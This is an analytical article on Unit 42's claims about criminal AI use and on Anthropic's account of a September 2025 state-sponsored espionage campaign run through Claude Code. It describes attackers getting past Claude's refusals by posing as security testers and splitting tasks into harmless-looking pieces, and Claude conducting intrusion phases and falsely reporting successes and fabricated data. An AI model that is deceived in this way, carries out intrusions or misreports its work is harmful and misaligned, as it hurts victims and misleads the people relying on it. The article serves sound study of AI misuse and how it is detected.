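# Unit 42's January 2026 analysis of criminal AI use and the September 2025 attack on 30 organizations

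## What did Unit 42 say in January 2026?

Unit 42 is the threat intelligence and incident response team of Palo Alto Networks, an American company that sells security products. In January 2026 it published an analysis of how criminals were adopting AI. It said that people had modified some large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to remove the restrictions on harmful use. It also said that AI lets attackers run large automated campaigns, and that these campaigns take less skill than they once did. Unit 42 cited the example of a September 2025 attack on 30 organizations in which AI executed about 90% of operations.

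Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, not Unit 42, discovered that attack. It detected the operation in mid-September 2025 because the attackers were using Claude to carry it out. Over ten days, Anthropic's investigators traced the extent of the operation, closed accounts as they identified them and notified affected organizations. Anthropic disclosed the case on 13 November 2025 in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, about two months before Unit 42 published its analysis.

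The figures therefore also come from Anthropic, in shortened form. Anthropic counted roughly 30 targets and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, so an attack "on 30 organizations" does not mean 30 break-ins. It estimated that AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical operations, so "about 90%" is the top of its range. Tactical operations are the individual technical steps of an intrusion and don't include choosing the targets or approving the major moves.

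The September attack is good evidence for the claim about automation but much weaker evidence for the claims about modified models and skill.

### Models and restrictions

A large language model learns from an enormous body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. This training is enough for it to write letters, answer questions and produce working computer code. Much of this is as useful to intruders as to defenders. For example, a model can find a flaw in a program for an owner who wants to repair it or for someone who wants to break in. Companies that offer models to the public therefore train them to refuse harmful requests and run filters that look for signs of misuse. If someone gets past both, the company can still shut the account, provided it notices.

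An unrestricted model is one that someone has altered, built or packaged so that it does not refuse requests. Sellers and security companies also call these models "dark LLMs" (large language models). Some of these products start from open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) so that anyone can run or alter a copy on their own machine. People can use such a copy without going through a company, so there is no account to close.

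Unit 42 had published a separate study of this market in November 2025, which overlaps with the January analysis and is easy to confuse with it. CyberScoop reported at the time that the researchers examined how underground forums advertise and sell AI hacking tools. According to SecurityWeek, they also analyzed two unrestricted models in detail, one of them WormGPT 4. The tools are sold much like ordinary business software. ITdaily's *Rise of dark LLMs lowers the barrier to cyberattacks* describes subscriptions with customer support, which criminals buy through Telegram channels and dark web forums, as well as free variants such as KawaiiGPT that run locally. Buyers get fluent phishing messages, which trick people into handing over passwords or opening harmful files, and usable fragments of malicious code.

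So there is evidence that modified models exist, but it doesn't come from the September attack. Those attackers used Claude with its restrictions in place, and got past the restrictions by posing as employees of security firms who were testing a client's defences.

### Agents, frameworks and the stages of an intrusion

A model by itself only returns text, so an attacker who asks it for code still has to run the code, read the error message and ask the next question. An AI agent is a model with tools, run by software called an agent framework. The framework provides the tools, memory and instructions, carries out what the model proposes and feeds the result back to it, repeating the cycle until the task ends or somebody stops it.

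The group behind the September 2025 attack wrote a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. According to Anthropic, the framework split an attack into small technical tasks, gave them to several instances of Claude, tracked the results and moved on to the next stage. The framework connected tools that were mostly ordinary open-source programs, the same ones professional testers use.

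Accounts of intrusions use common terms for the stages. In reconnaissance, attackers survey the target to learn which machines face the internet, what software they run, and where that software may be weak. They then get in through a flaw or with a stolen password. Once inside, they gather more credentials (passwords, keys, certificates) and use them to move from one system to another, which is called lateral movement. Exfiltration is taking the data out. Defenders classify attackers' methods with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of tactics and techniques. They recognise a particular attack by its indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as the addresses it came from and the fingerprints of its files. An intrusion can be quick, and Unit 42 has promoted its 2025 incident report with the finding that attackers reach exfiltration within an hour.

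Much of this work is more tedious than difficult. Someone has to check hundreds of services for weak spots, or try one stolen password against every database on a network. An agent framework can take over that labour and work on several targets at once, whereas a human team would have to take them in turn or hire more people. On this point, the September attack fits Unit 42's claim well. The human operators entered the targets and approved the major steps, while the framework surveyed several organizations in parallel.

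"Large automated campaign" can also mean something simpler, such as a criminal having a model write ten thousand different phishing emails and a script send them. That takes no agent framework, and somebody still has to do the rest of the intrusion by hand. When ITdaily reports that unrestricted models support large automated campaigns, the models in question produce phishing texts and code fragments. Evidence that such models sell well therefore doesn't show that their buyers can do what the September attackers did.

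### Criminals, states and the skill barrier

The skill barrier is the technical knowledge a person needs to carry out a given attack. How much knowledge is needed matters more for some attackers than for others, and the January analysis was about criminals, who want money. They may lock a victim's files and demand payment, threaten to publish stolen data, or sell their access to someone else. Any organization that can pay will do as a victim, so criminals can try many targets and move on from those that are hard to break into. Extortionists also have to reveal themselves to the victim at some point in order to demand payment.

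State groups that seek intelligence work differently from criminals. They want specific information from specific organizations, prefer that the victim never finds out, and have salaried staff and time. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic (2026) treats suspected state-sponsored groups and financially motivated criminals as separate kinds of actor, alongside commercial spyware vendors and state propaganda institutions.

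The September 2025 attack was an intelligence operation. Anthropic labeled the group behind it GTG-1002, judged it to be sponsored by the Chinese state, and called the operation "well-resourced" and "professionally coordinated". The initial targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. There were signs that the group passed its access to other teams for longer-term use, as one would expect of an intelligence service but not of someone seeking a quick payment.

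This makes the campaign an awkward example for a claim about criminals who lack skill. The people who ran it could design a framework, connect it to a set of tools and judge when to let it proceed. The case shows that a capable group can do a great deal of work with a few operators, but not whether a person without that capability could have done the same. Anthropic did draw the wider conclusion, writing that less experienced and less well-resourced groups "can now potentially perform large-scale attacks of this nature". "Potentially" makes that a forecast, whereas Unit 42 claims that the campaigns already take less skill than they once did.

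Later evidence may still support it. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* covers the September 2026 threat report, and according to its summary, AI has removed the skill advantage that state-sponsored hackers once had over lone criminals. But the activity in that report dates from December 2025 onwards, so most of it happened after Unit 42 wrote its analysis.

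### What Unit 42 can see, and what its parent sells

Unit 42 is well placed to know what happens to large organizations under attack. Companies call it in after serious security incidents, and it responded to more than 750 major ones in 2025, in every major industry and more than 50 countries, according to its *Incident Response Report* (2026). The clients were large organizations that faced extortion, network intrusions, data theft and long-running espionage. Unit 42 also draws on data from its parent company's products, which run on the networks of more than 70,000 customers. In one study of 405 samples of malicious software that uses AI in some way, it found that 12 had turned up on computers protected by its parent's software.

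Both sources largely miss small firms that buy no such products and hire no such team. An investigator on the victim's side can see what an attacker did to the network, but generally not the conversation with the model that led up to it, unless the attacker leaves logs behind. Anthropic, which runs Claude, could read what the September attackers typed, but says it can see only the use of Claude. Estimating how much of an attack AI performed depends heavily on having a record of the attacker's exchanges with the model, which is one reason Unit 42 had to take its figure from Anthropic.

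Palo Alto Networks has a clear commercial interest in this argument. It sells firewalls, cloud security, identity management and intrusion detection software, and Unit 42 sells incident response, consulting and round-the-clock monitoring. All of these are easier to sell to customers who believe that attacks are getting faster and attackers more numerous. In May 2026 the company used this argument to sell a new service. Palo Alto Networks' *A New Era of Security* (2026) introduced Frontier AI Defense and warned that organizations had a limited window to get ahead of autonomous AI attacks.

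Palo Alto Networks also later joined a project led by Anthropic, the source of its example. CyberScoop reports that in April 2026 Anthropic brought Palo Alto Networks and other large technology companies together in Project Glasswing, an initiative to find and address security defects with Anthropic's Mythos model. The project cannot have shaped the January analysis, which came first. But when the two companies agree about AI attacks later in 2026, their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected companies.

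An interest of this kind is only a reason to check a claim. Unit 42 has also published findings that are bad for business. In the study of 12 malware samples, for example, it concluded that AI malware was overwhelmingly proof-of-concept code, security testing and researchers' submissions, though it added that the company's products had blocked every sample that would otherwise have reached a customer.

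Unit 42 has not always made as strong a claim as it did in January. In coverage of its November 2025 study, unrestricted models "lower" the barrier for less skilled attackers rather than remove it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Low-Skilled Cybercriminals Use AI to Perform "Vibe Extortion" Attacks* recounts a case from a report of 17 February 2026 that illustrates the difference. An extortionist had a model write a professional strategy, with deadlines and pressure tactics, then recorded the threat in bed, visibly drunk, reading the script off a screen. The script was polished, but the threat still lacked technical depth. In a 2026 interview, Unit 42's threat intelligence leads described campaigns that used AI as "nascent" and said these campaigns had not yet had major impacts, though they expected this to change as more attackers adopted the technology.

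By the end of August 2026, Unit 42 had changed its tone, warning that AI agents had shifted the balance of power from defenders to attackers. Its executive Sam Rubin told CyberScoop that "we're starting to see the early waves of this threat in the wild". A few days later, *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2026) described an attack that Unit 42 had investigated itself, in which the attacker used autonomous agents to breach a company's network within hours.

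## What happened in the September 2025 attack?

Nearly everything outsiders know about the September 2025 attack comes from Anthropic. In November 2025, the company published a 13-page report and a shorter summary for general readers. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, gave interviews. On 17 December, Logan Graham, who leads the team that studies what malicious users could do with Anthropic's models, testified under oath to two subcommittees of the US House of Representatives. The transcript is the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). These accounts agree on the main events but differ on some details, and security researchers have complained that outsiders can check little of the story.

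### The tool and the people who set it up

The attackers' main tool was Claude Code, a commercial product for programmers that works in the terminal, the text window where they type commands (Anthropic, 2025). The user asks for something in ordinary language, and Claude Code reads the existing files, writes code and runs it, much of which an intruder also needs done.

In August 2025, Anthropic described an earlier case, which it called "vibe hacking", in which a criminal used a coding agent to carry out operations on victims' networks. The operation began with compromised remote-access connections, and people directed it throughout. Anthropic considered the September attack an escalation because it was larger and people intervened much less often.

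Getting to that point took a lot of human work. Claude Code doesn't come with a way of attacking 30 organizations, so the group had to build a framework that handled scripts and servers and made sure each step ran properly. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Klein called this framework the hardest part of the system and said that people had to put it together.

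The group connected Claude to outside tools using the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced for this purpose in November 2024. The group set up several specialized servers, each giving Claude access to one kind of tool. Claude could use them to run programs on machines set up for security testing, operate a web browser, analyze code, and test whether a suspected weakness was real. The group spent almost all of its own development effort on making standard tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, work together.

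The framework used Claude to help plan each attack by breaking it into small tasks, which other instances of Claude carried out. The attackers misled Claude about who they were and what the work was for.

It is a little odd that a Chinese state group would use an American company's product, which the company could monitor. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she would have expected such a group to build something in-house, and concluded that the attackers wanted to be seen. Graham told Congress that they had probably chosen Claude because it was good at coding and at working as an agent, and that American limits on chip exports had kept China from training models as capable. Anthropic supports those limits, so it has a reason to prefer this explanation. But the group spread its work over many accounts and hid where its traffic came from, which would be strange if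 it wanted publicity.

Graham testified that the campaign used no fundamentally novel methods of attack, only existing ones applied at scale. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, later reached a similar conclusion by comparing GTG-1002 with 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The group got the maximum risk score of 100. It used 30 techniques from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, compared with 16 for the median account, but several accounts with low risk scores used more than 30. The researchers thought the group stood out because its framework let the model link many stages of an attack together and decide what to do along the way.

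### Choosing the targets and surveying them

People chose whom to attack. According to Klein, an operator entered a target and clicked a button to start the framework. Anthropic describes Claude's part in this first phase as minimal.

Claude did nearly all of the second phase, reconnaissance. It kept a separate record for each target so that information about different organizations didn't get mixed up. It listed the systems it could find, studied how users logged in to them and looked for possible weaknesses. It catalogued hundreds of services for some targets.

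In one of the successful intrusions, Claude also surveyed the victim's network from inside. It mapped the layout and identified the most valuable systems, including databases and the platforms that schedule and run other programs. So the phases in Anthropic's report didn't strictly follow each other, because an attacker who gets in has a new network to survey and repeats the cycle.

The accounts differ on what happened next. Klein told CyberScoop that Claude returned a list of what it had found and did not start testing for weaknesses until a person had reviewed it. Graham also wrote in testimony that the operators reviewed the survey and chose the next step. But in the worked example in Anthropic's report, Claude goes straight from the survey to finding and testing a weakness, and a person appears only afterwards. The operators may have handled some targets more cautiously than others, or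 the example may leave out a check.

### Finding a way in

The third phase was to find a weakness and show that it was real. In Anthropic's example, Claude spent one to four hours scanning the target, identifying a flaw of a known type, researching how to exploit it, writing code to do so, confirming that the code worked and writing a report. A person then took two to ten minutes to read the report and approve the attack. Claude used the code to enter the network and began looking around inside. The example gives times as ranges, so it is probably a typical sequence and not the log of one break-in.

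Claude had already written the attack code and tested it on the target before anyone was asked to authorize anything. The operator then decided whether to use this way in.

In two to ten minutes, the operators could read a report and perhaps question one or two of its claims, but they couldn't repeat hours of scanning and analysis. In most cases they must have relied on Claude's description of what it had found, which was risky because some of those descriptions were wrong.

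### Passwords and movement inside the network

After the operators approved, Claude began collecting credentials. It found them in internal services and in configuration files, where programs often keep the passwords and certificates they need to connect to each other. It then tried the credentials on one system after another and recorded which systems each one opened and at what level of privilege.

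In this phase, Claude also moved laterally, using the stolen credentials to reach databases, internal APIs, stores of packaged software and logging systems. Each new system could yield more credentials, and Claude chose where to go next based on what it found.

Anthropic is inconsistent about how closely people controlled lateral movement. In its overview of the operation, it says humans authorized the use of stolen credentials for this, but in its description of the phase, it says they only reviewed the credentials and authorized access to "particularly sensitive systems". If the second account is right, Claude moved through the rest of the network without human approval.

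### Sorting the stolen data and keeping records

According to Anthropic, Claude acted most independently when collecting data. At one technology company, the attackers directed it to search databases and other systems, extract data, pick out proprietary information and sort everything by intelligence value. From other victims, it extracted user credentials, system configurations and sensitive operational data.

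In the report's example of this phase, Claude worked for two to six hours. It logged in to a database with stolen credentials, worked out its structure, and extracted account details and scrambled passwords. It identified the accounts with the most privileges and created a new account so the attackers could return later. It then downloaded the results, sorted them and wrote a summary. An operator spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the summary and approving the final list of what to take.

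In this example too, Claude had already created the hidden account and downloaded the data by the time the operator stepped in to give approval. The operator seems to have been left to decide which data the group would take out and keep. In a letter summarizing the campaign, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) likewise listed the choice of which information to exfiltrate among the decisions that people made.

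Claude's ability to sort the data may have been as useful to the group as its ability to steal it. Someone has to read stolen files before an intelligence service can use them, and a large database can take analysts a long time. Much more data went into the model than came out as text, so Anthropic inferred that Claude was doing this reading. This also means some of the stolen material passed through Anthropic's service, which is presumably how its investigators could describe what the attackers took.

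Anthropic lists documentation as the sixth and last phase, but Claude kept records throughout. Without needing any human decisions, it wrote organized files on the services it had discovered, the credentials and data it had collected, the methods it had used and the progress of each attack. With these files, one operator could take over from another or resume an attack after an interruption, and Claude could continue work that lasted several days without anyone explaining the background again. The files would also have made it easier to pass access to other teams, as the group appears to have done.

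### How often people stepped in

Anthropic estimated that each hacking campaign needed human intervention at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points". If "campaign" means the attack on one target, and all 30 attacks had been completed, the operators would have made 120 to 180 such decisions. Since most of the attacks failed, the real number was probably much lower.

Klein told the Wall Street Journal that in these moments the operator would tell Claude to continue or stop, thank it for the information, or say something like "Oh, that doesn't look right, Claude, are you sure?" The Verge repeated his remarks in an article, and a copy is at thevergetoday.pages.dev. The operator sounds like a manager who reads reports and doesn't do the fieldwork. Graham's preliminary estimate was that one such operator and Claude did the work of a ten-person team. Anthropic's estimate of the same division of labour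 was that AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

Between these decisions, Claude made thousands of requests at its peak, often several per second, which no human team could match. Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" in its summary, which was about a thousand times too high, and corrected it the next day.

Klein said the logs showed activity mostly between nine in the morning and six in the evening, with none at weekends or during what appeared to be a Chinese holiday. Graham added that the operators took lunch breaks. Anthropic used this pattern as part of its case that the group was Chinese, but it may also reflect how much the system depended on people. Michael Coates, a security investor and former Twitter executive, told the same congressional hearing that AI agents would free attackers from the limits of time of day and sleep. The September framework could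 work for hours without help, so in principle the operators could have left it running overnight, but it seems they mostly didn't. Perhaps it got stuck too often without someone to check its results, or perhaps they didn't want it running unsupervised in a foreign ministry's network.

 The foreign ministry is only an illustration, since Anthropic has not said which government agencies the group attacked.

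### What the model got wrong

Claude made mistakes that hindered the attackers. It reported obtaining credentials that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. Graham added that it sometimes reported success when it had failed.

Anthropic has not published a count of how often this happened, and its descriptions vary. According to the full report, Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". The summary for general readers mentions only occasional errors, while Graham told Congress that the models "frequently hallucinated", or made things up. The full report is the most precise of the three because it distinguishes exaggeration from fabrication.

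Some of these errors are easier to catch than others. The attackers would discover a false password when the login failed, though the attempt might alert the victim's security staff. Discovering that a supposedly secret document is public, or that Claude has rated a dull file as valuable intelligence, takes longer because someone has to know the subject. Claude also wrote the records of the operation, so any mistake the operators missed could have ended up in the files they relied on later.

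Anthropic concluded that the attackers had to validate every result Claude claimed, and that this remained an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It is hard to see how they could have validated every result in reviews that lasted a few minutes. Either they checked more than the worked examples show, or they let some errors through.

### What the attackers got

Anthropic has never published an exact number of successful intrusions. It wrote of "a handful" in its report and "a small number" in its summary, and Graham testified that a majority of the attempts failed. The Record's *Chinese state hackers used Anthropic AI systems in dozens of attacks* gives the number as "several". The most specific figure comes from the Wall Street Journal's reporting, in the version at thevergetoday.pages.dev. It reported that four victims lost sensitive data, or roughly one target in eight. CyberScoop's article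 opens with the group breaching at least 30 organizations, which confuses the targets with the victims.

Anthropic did not name the victims, but it wrote that the group gained access to "major technology corporations and government agencies". Guru and colleagues added in June 2026 that the victims included government and critical infrastructure targets in more than one country. The original list of targets doesn't mention "critical infrastructure", but American officials use the term broadly to include chemical plants, banks and technology companies, so it doesn't necessarily refer to additional victims.

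Several members of Congress treated the campaign as an attack on the United States. According to the Wall Street Journal, the group failed to breach the US government, and Graham described the targets as belonging to "foreign governments and global companies". American companies may well have been among the targets, but Anthropic has not said so in its report or in Graham's testimony.

Anthropic has disclosed only the categories of data the attackers took: credentials, system configurations, proprietary information and operational data. It described the total as a large amount of private data, but has not said how large, what the information was about or how much damage the loss did. The number of break-ins is therefore a poor guide to how well the campaign went. One useful database could justify 26 failures for an intelligence service in a way that four databases of little interest would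 not.

### How Anthropic detected the attack and responded

Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first offensive activity it could confirm. Its automated systems for finding misuse include classifiers, which are programs trained to recognize suspicious requests, and rules that search for known patterns. One of these systems raised an alert, and human investigators took over. In its report, Anthropic said it detected the attack because the activity was sustained.

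At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner asked why it had taken so long. Graham answered that the group had concealed the source of its traffic, split the work into pieces that each looked harmless, and deceived the model about the purpose. An investigator who saw a single request might have had no reason to worry, since professional security testers make similar requests every day, and the pattern became visible only when someone looked at the requests together.

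During the ten-day investigation, Anthropic closed accounts as it found them. This limited the harm from each account, but those it had not yet found stayed open. Including the two weeks before detection, the group may have had some use of Claude for up to about three and a half weeks.

The investigators themselves used Claude to work through the enormous amount of data from the case. They gave information to the authorities and notified affected organizations "as appropriate", so it is unclear whether they contacted all 30 targets or only those in real danger. Anthropic shared indicators of compromise with partners, including other AI developers, under existing agreements, but Klein said the company didn't want to release them publicly.

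Anthropic also improved its classifiers for cyberattacks, added ways to detect similar behaviour, and began prototyping a system to catch autonomous attacks earlier.

Closing an account stops an attacker from using Claude, but it doesn't remove the attacker from a network. In the worked example, Claude had created a hidden account in the victim's database, and the group had apparently passed some of its access to other teams, who may not have needed Claude. The notice mattered more than the ban to organizations already breached, because they still had to find the hidden accounts, replace the stolen credentials and work out what the attackers had copied.

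## What does "AI executed about 90% of operations" mean?

Unit 42's wording left out two of Anthropic's qualifications. Anthropic put the share at 80 to 90% of tactical operations, and it described the 30 organizations as targets, only a few of which the group breached. VentureBeat also rounded up, opening its article on the attack with hackers who "automated 90% of an espionage campaign".

Anthropic's percentage covers the whole operation, including the attempts that failed. If about 26 of 30 failed, much of that work probably went into surveying and probing organizations that the group never entered. Automated network scanners were doing much of that kind of work long before language models. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, made a related complaint, quoted by CyberScoop, that outsiders don't know which tasks AI sped up and which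 "could have been done with standard tooling". When Claude starts a scanner that checks hundreds of services, AI has executed the operation, but a simple script could have started the same scanner.

### What the percentage is a percentage of

Anthropic has not been consistent about what the figure is a percentage of. Its full report refers to "tactical operations" in one place and "all tactical work" in another, while in its summary for general readers, AI performed 80 to 90% of "the campaign". IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing* paraphrases Logan Graham's testimony to Congress, giving the figure as "upward of 80-90%" of the human tasks an attack needs.

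These wordings can give quite different results. Anthropic also put the human operators' share at 10 to 20% of "total effort", as if this were what remained after Claude's share. But people did some of the tactical work and nearly all of the rest, so their share of the total must be larger than their share of the tactical work. If tactical steps made up three quarters of the effort and Claude did 90% of them, Claude would have done about two thirds of the whole campaign.

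Anthropic doesn't explain how it calculated the 90% figure. It cites an analysis of "operational tempo, request volumes, and activity patterns" but gives no formula or totals and doesn't define what counts as one operation. The tempo is good evidence that people were not typing each command, since nobody can send several requests a second for long, but it isn't precise enough to show whether the AI's share was 80% or 90%.

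Counting actions would probably have given a higher figure than the one Anthropic published. At two requests a second, Claude would make 7,200 requests in an hour. The operators made at most about 180 major decisions in the whole operation, so that hour alone would put Claude's share above 97%.

Measured by time, Claude's share also seems to be above 90%. In both of Anthropic's worked examples, which give times as ranges, Claude works for hours and the operator for minutes. Claude accounts for about 95 to 97% of the total time if its shortest time is paired with the operator's shortest, and its longest with the operator's longest. Pairing Claude's shortest time with the operator's longest gives about 86%.

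So the investigators must have weighted the actions somehow, or made an overall judgement after reading the logs. Their "80 to 90%" is then an expert estimate with a wide margin. It has some value because only they had the logs, but Unit 42's "about 90%" reads more like a measurement.

### One intrusion, four measures

The 90% figure could measure at least four things: the number of actions the AI took, the hours of labour it saved, the share of decisions it made, or the importance of its work to the result. These measures can give very different percentages for the same attack.

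An operator picks a company, starts the framework and sends it 20 instructions over two days. Claude issues 1,980 commands. Claude's part would have taken a specialist 50 hours by hand, and the operator's part takes 10 hours. Someone who reads the log afterwards finds 40 decisions that affected the course of the intrusion, 24 made by Claude and 16 by the operator. In one of those 16, the operator sends Claude back to an old test server that Claude had dismissed as worthless, because the operator has seen such servers before. The server holds a password that opens the company's main database.

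| Measure | Claude | Operator | Claude's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 1,980 commands | 20 instructions | 99% |
| Labour, in specialist hours | 50 | 10 | 83% |
| Decisions | 24 | 16 | 60% |
| Importance to success | Saved a week of work | Found the way to the database | No single figure |

The last row has no percentage because contributions to a success don't have to add up to 100%. This intrusion would have failed without the operator's hint. Without Claude, the operator might have reached the same database a week later, or might have decided that the company wasn't worth a week's work. If the intrusion needed both of them, it makes little sense to ask which did 90% of it.

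Someone could accurately describe this one intrusion as 99%, 83% or 60% the work of AI, depending on the measure. Anthropic's words "work" and "effort" fit labour best. Labour is also the right measure for Unit 42's claim about large automated campaigns, because it determines how many targets a small group can handle. The third and fourth measures matter more for the claim about skill, but readers can infer little about either from the published figure.

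*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, tries to address the fourth by assessing "uplift", meaning how much more harm an attacker did with AI than without it. It looks at speed, scale and depth separately. This is a better question but harder to answer, because nobody can observe how the same attack would have gone without the model.

### Why ten percentage points matter

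If the figure does measure labour, some simple arithmetic shows what it would mean for an attacker. Let *a* be the share of the labour that AI does. Let *v* be the human time needed to check each unit of the AI's work, as a fraction of the time a person would have needed to do that unit by hand. One person working with the AI then does the work of

1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a* × *v*)

people. The first term in the denominator is the work left for the human, and the second is the checking.

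Suppose a job would take a specialist 100 hours and nobody checks the AI's work. If AI does 80% of the job, 20 hours remain and one person can do the work of five. If it does 90%, 10 hours remain and one person can do the work of ten. Unit 42 kept only the top of Anthropic's 80% to 90% range, which implies half as much human labour as the bottom.

Checking the AI's work changes the result considerably. If checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work, the operator in the 80% case spends 8 hours checking and 20 hours on the remaining work. In the 90% case, those figures are 9 and 10 hours.

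| Cost of checking (*v*) | AI does 80% | AI does 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 3.1 |

*Number of people whose work one person can do. These are illustrations, not estimates of the September 2025 attack.*

The more time checking takes, the less the AI's share matters. Checking also limits how many people one person can replace. With *v* at 0.1, that limit is ten even if the AI does all the work, because the one person would spend the whole time checking.

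Jacob Klein's estimate that the campaign would otherwise have taken "a team of about 10 folks" matches the 90% case with no checking at all. The match may be a coincidence, or one number may have suggested the other. It sits awkwardly with Anthropic's own statement that the attackers had to validate everything Claude claimed. (VentureBeat credits Anthropic's report with a different comparison, "10-15 skilled operators" and months of preparation, but neither appears in the report.)

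Checking Claude's work may have taken little time. In Anthropic's worked examples, the review takes roughly 3 to 6% as long as Claude's work, if the shorter review times are paired with the shorter work times and the longer with the longer. If an hour of Claude's time replaced an hour of a specialist's, *v* would be around 0.05, and an AI doing 90% of the labour would let one person do the work of about seven. Claude was faster than a person, so *v* would be even lower on this basis. But the examples count only the reviews at the approval stage, not the time an operator loses by acting on something Claude made up.

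Invented results therefore take up the attacker's time in two ways, because somebody has to check all the results and then redo the false ones. In the earlier example of a 100-hour job, AI does 90% of the work, and checking takes a tenth as long as doing that work by hand. If a tenth of the AI's work is false and the operator redoes it by hand, the operator spends 10 hours on the original human share, 9 on checking and 9 on repairs. The total is 28 hours, so one person does the work of 3.6 people, the same as with an error-free AI that does 80% of the job. A count of operations would miss this loss because it includes failed attempts, so a model that tries 100 wrong passwords has executed more operations than one that finds the right password first.

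The formula also leaves out the framework, which Klein called the hardest part of the system to build. Suppose, again for illustration, that the framework took 500 hours to build and that a human team would have needed 100 hours for each of 30 targets. With AI doing 90% and *v* at 0.1, the operators work 19 hours per target, or 570 in all. Including the 500 hours of construction lowers the gain from 5.3 to 2.8. With 300 targets, the gain would be 4.8. An attacker gets the full benefit only by using the framework many times or by getting it from somebody who has already built it.

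### Why a high share doesn't mean low skill

People often delegate work they could do themselves, and programmers who use Claude Code for ordinary purposes delegate a lot of it. So the fact that AI executed about 90% of operations doesn't mean the humans could have done only 10% without it.

The best evidence on this is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic had a model list the meaningful decisions in each session and sort them into planning (what to do, and what counts as finished) and execution (which files to change, which commands to run). On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions. Claude's share of execution in ordinary use is therefore close to the bottom of the range reported for the September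 attack. The two figures come from different methods and aren't equivalent, but an AI can clearly do 80% of the execution for a person who knows what they are doing.

In that study, more expert users got more work out of the model per instruction. Anthropic used the transcripts to rate each user's expertise in the task on a five-point scale. Claude typically took about five actions per instruction from a novice and about twelve per instruction from an expert. Part of this gap reflects differences in the tasks and the users, but each step up the scale was still associated with about 9% more actions after Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its value, the user's occupation and the model.

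Experience has a similar effect. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* covers an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let Claude proceed without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. They had stopped approving every step and intervened when something looked wrong, much as Klein described the operators in the September attack doing.

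This evidence doesn't prove that the September operators were experts. The people in these studies were mostly doing legitimate work, and in the study of 400,000 sessions, expertise meant understanding the task, not programming ability. Most of the advantage came from moving from novice to intermediate. An attacker with a working knowledge of networks might therefore do nearly as well as an expert, which gives some support to Unit 42's view.

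An outsider also can't infer the operators' skill from the range of methods they used, because Claude can supply techniques that its user doesn't know. In Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), which covers the same 832 banned accounts as the study by Guru and colleagues, the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

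A user's skill is easier to see when the model gets something wrong. Among Claude Code sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of those with expert users still reached a verified success, compared with 4% of those with novices. Novices were also about three times as likely as everyone else to give up without producing any code. In the September attack, the operator who asked Claude whether a result was right had to know enough to doubt it. If Claude did 90% of the work, asking that question was part of the 10% done by humans.

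## How well supported is the account of the attack?

Almost everything in Anthropic's account of the September 2025 attack, including its estimate that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, depends on logs that outsiders have not seen. The logs are good evidence that somebody used Claude to try to break into a range of large organizations. Anthropic has published much less to support that estimate or its claim that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

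### What Anthropic saw and what it published

Because the attackers worked through Claude, Anthropic could read their instructions, Claude's replies and the output of the connected tools. Few investigators see an attack this closely. But Anthropic couldn't see what the attackers did without Claude, and it saw the victims' networks mainly through Claude's tools.

Claude sometimes reported success when it had failed, so the operators and anyone who later read the logs had to check its claims. Anthropic wrote that its investigation "validated a handful of successful intrusions", which suggests that it did not rely on Claude's reports alone, but it did not explain how. Records copied from inside a victim's database would be strong evidence, and confirmation from the victim would be stronger.

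Anthropic went well beyond its logs in one place, where it wrote that the case "likely reflects consistent patterns of behavior across frontier AI models". It acknowledged in the same sentence that it could see only the use of Claude, and one campaign on one company's model can't show what people are doing with the others.

Anthropic's published account gives the approximate number of targets, the kinds of organization, the stages of the attack, the general types of tools and two worked examples. It contains no prompts, code, logs or indicators of compromise. Anthropic did not name any of the targets, as The Verge noted in *Hackers use Anthropic's AI model Claude once again*. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a republished New York Times article, added that Anthropic did not say how it had become aware of the attack or how it had identified the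 hackers. Jacob Klein and Logan Graham partly answered both questions in interviews and testimony, but they work for Anthropic.

A victim, a government or another security company could confirm the account without relying on Anthropic. Some of them should be able to, since Anthropic said it had notified affected organizations and coordinated with the authorities. Graham testified to Congress under oath in December 2025, which made it riskier for Anthropic to mislead anyone but did not provide independent confirmation of the attack.

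MITRE ATT&CK also lists the attack among its campaigns, but its entry, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*, cites Anthropic's own report as its source, so the listing is not independent confirmation.

Anthropic's November 2025 report on the attack included no indicators of compromise and no second company's account to compare. Anthropic has since published more about another case, a Russian espionage operation. Its September 2026 threat report named the malware and included indicators of compromise that defenders can look for in their own records. It also cited a July 2026 Microsoft report that described the same method of stealing data and delivering malware, so defenders can compare the two companies' accounts.

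### The missing technical evidence

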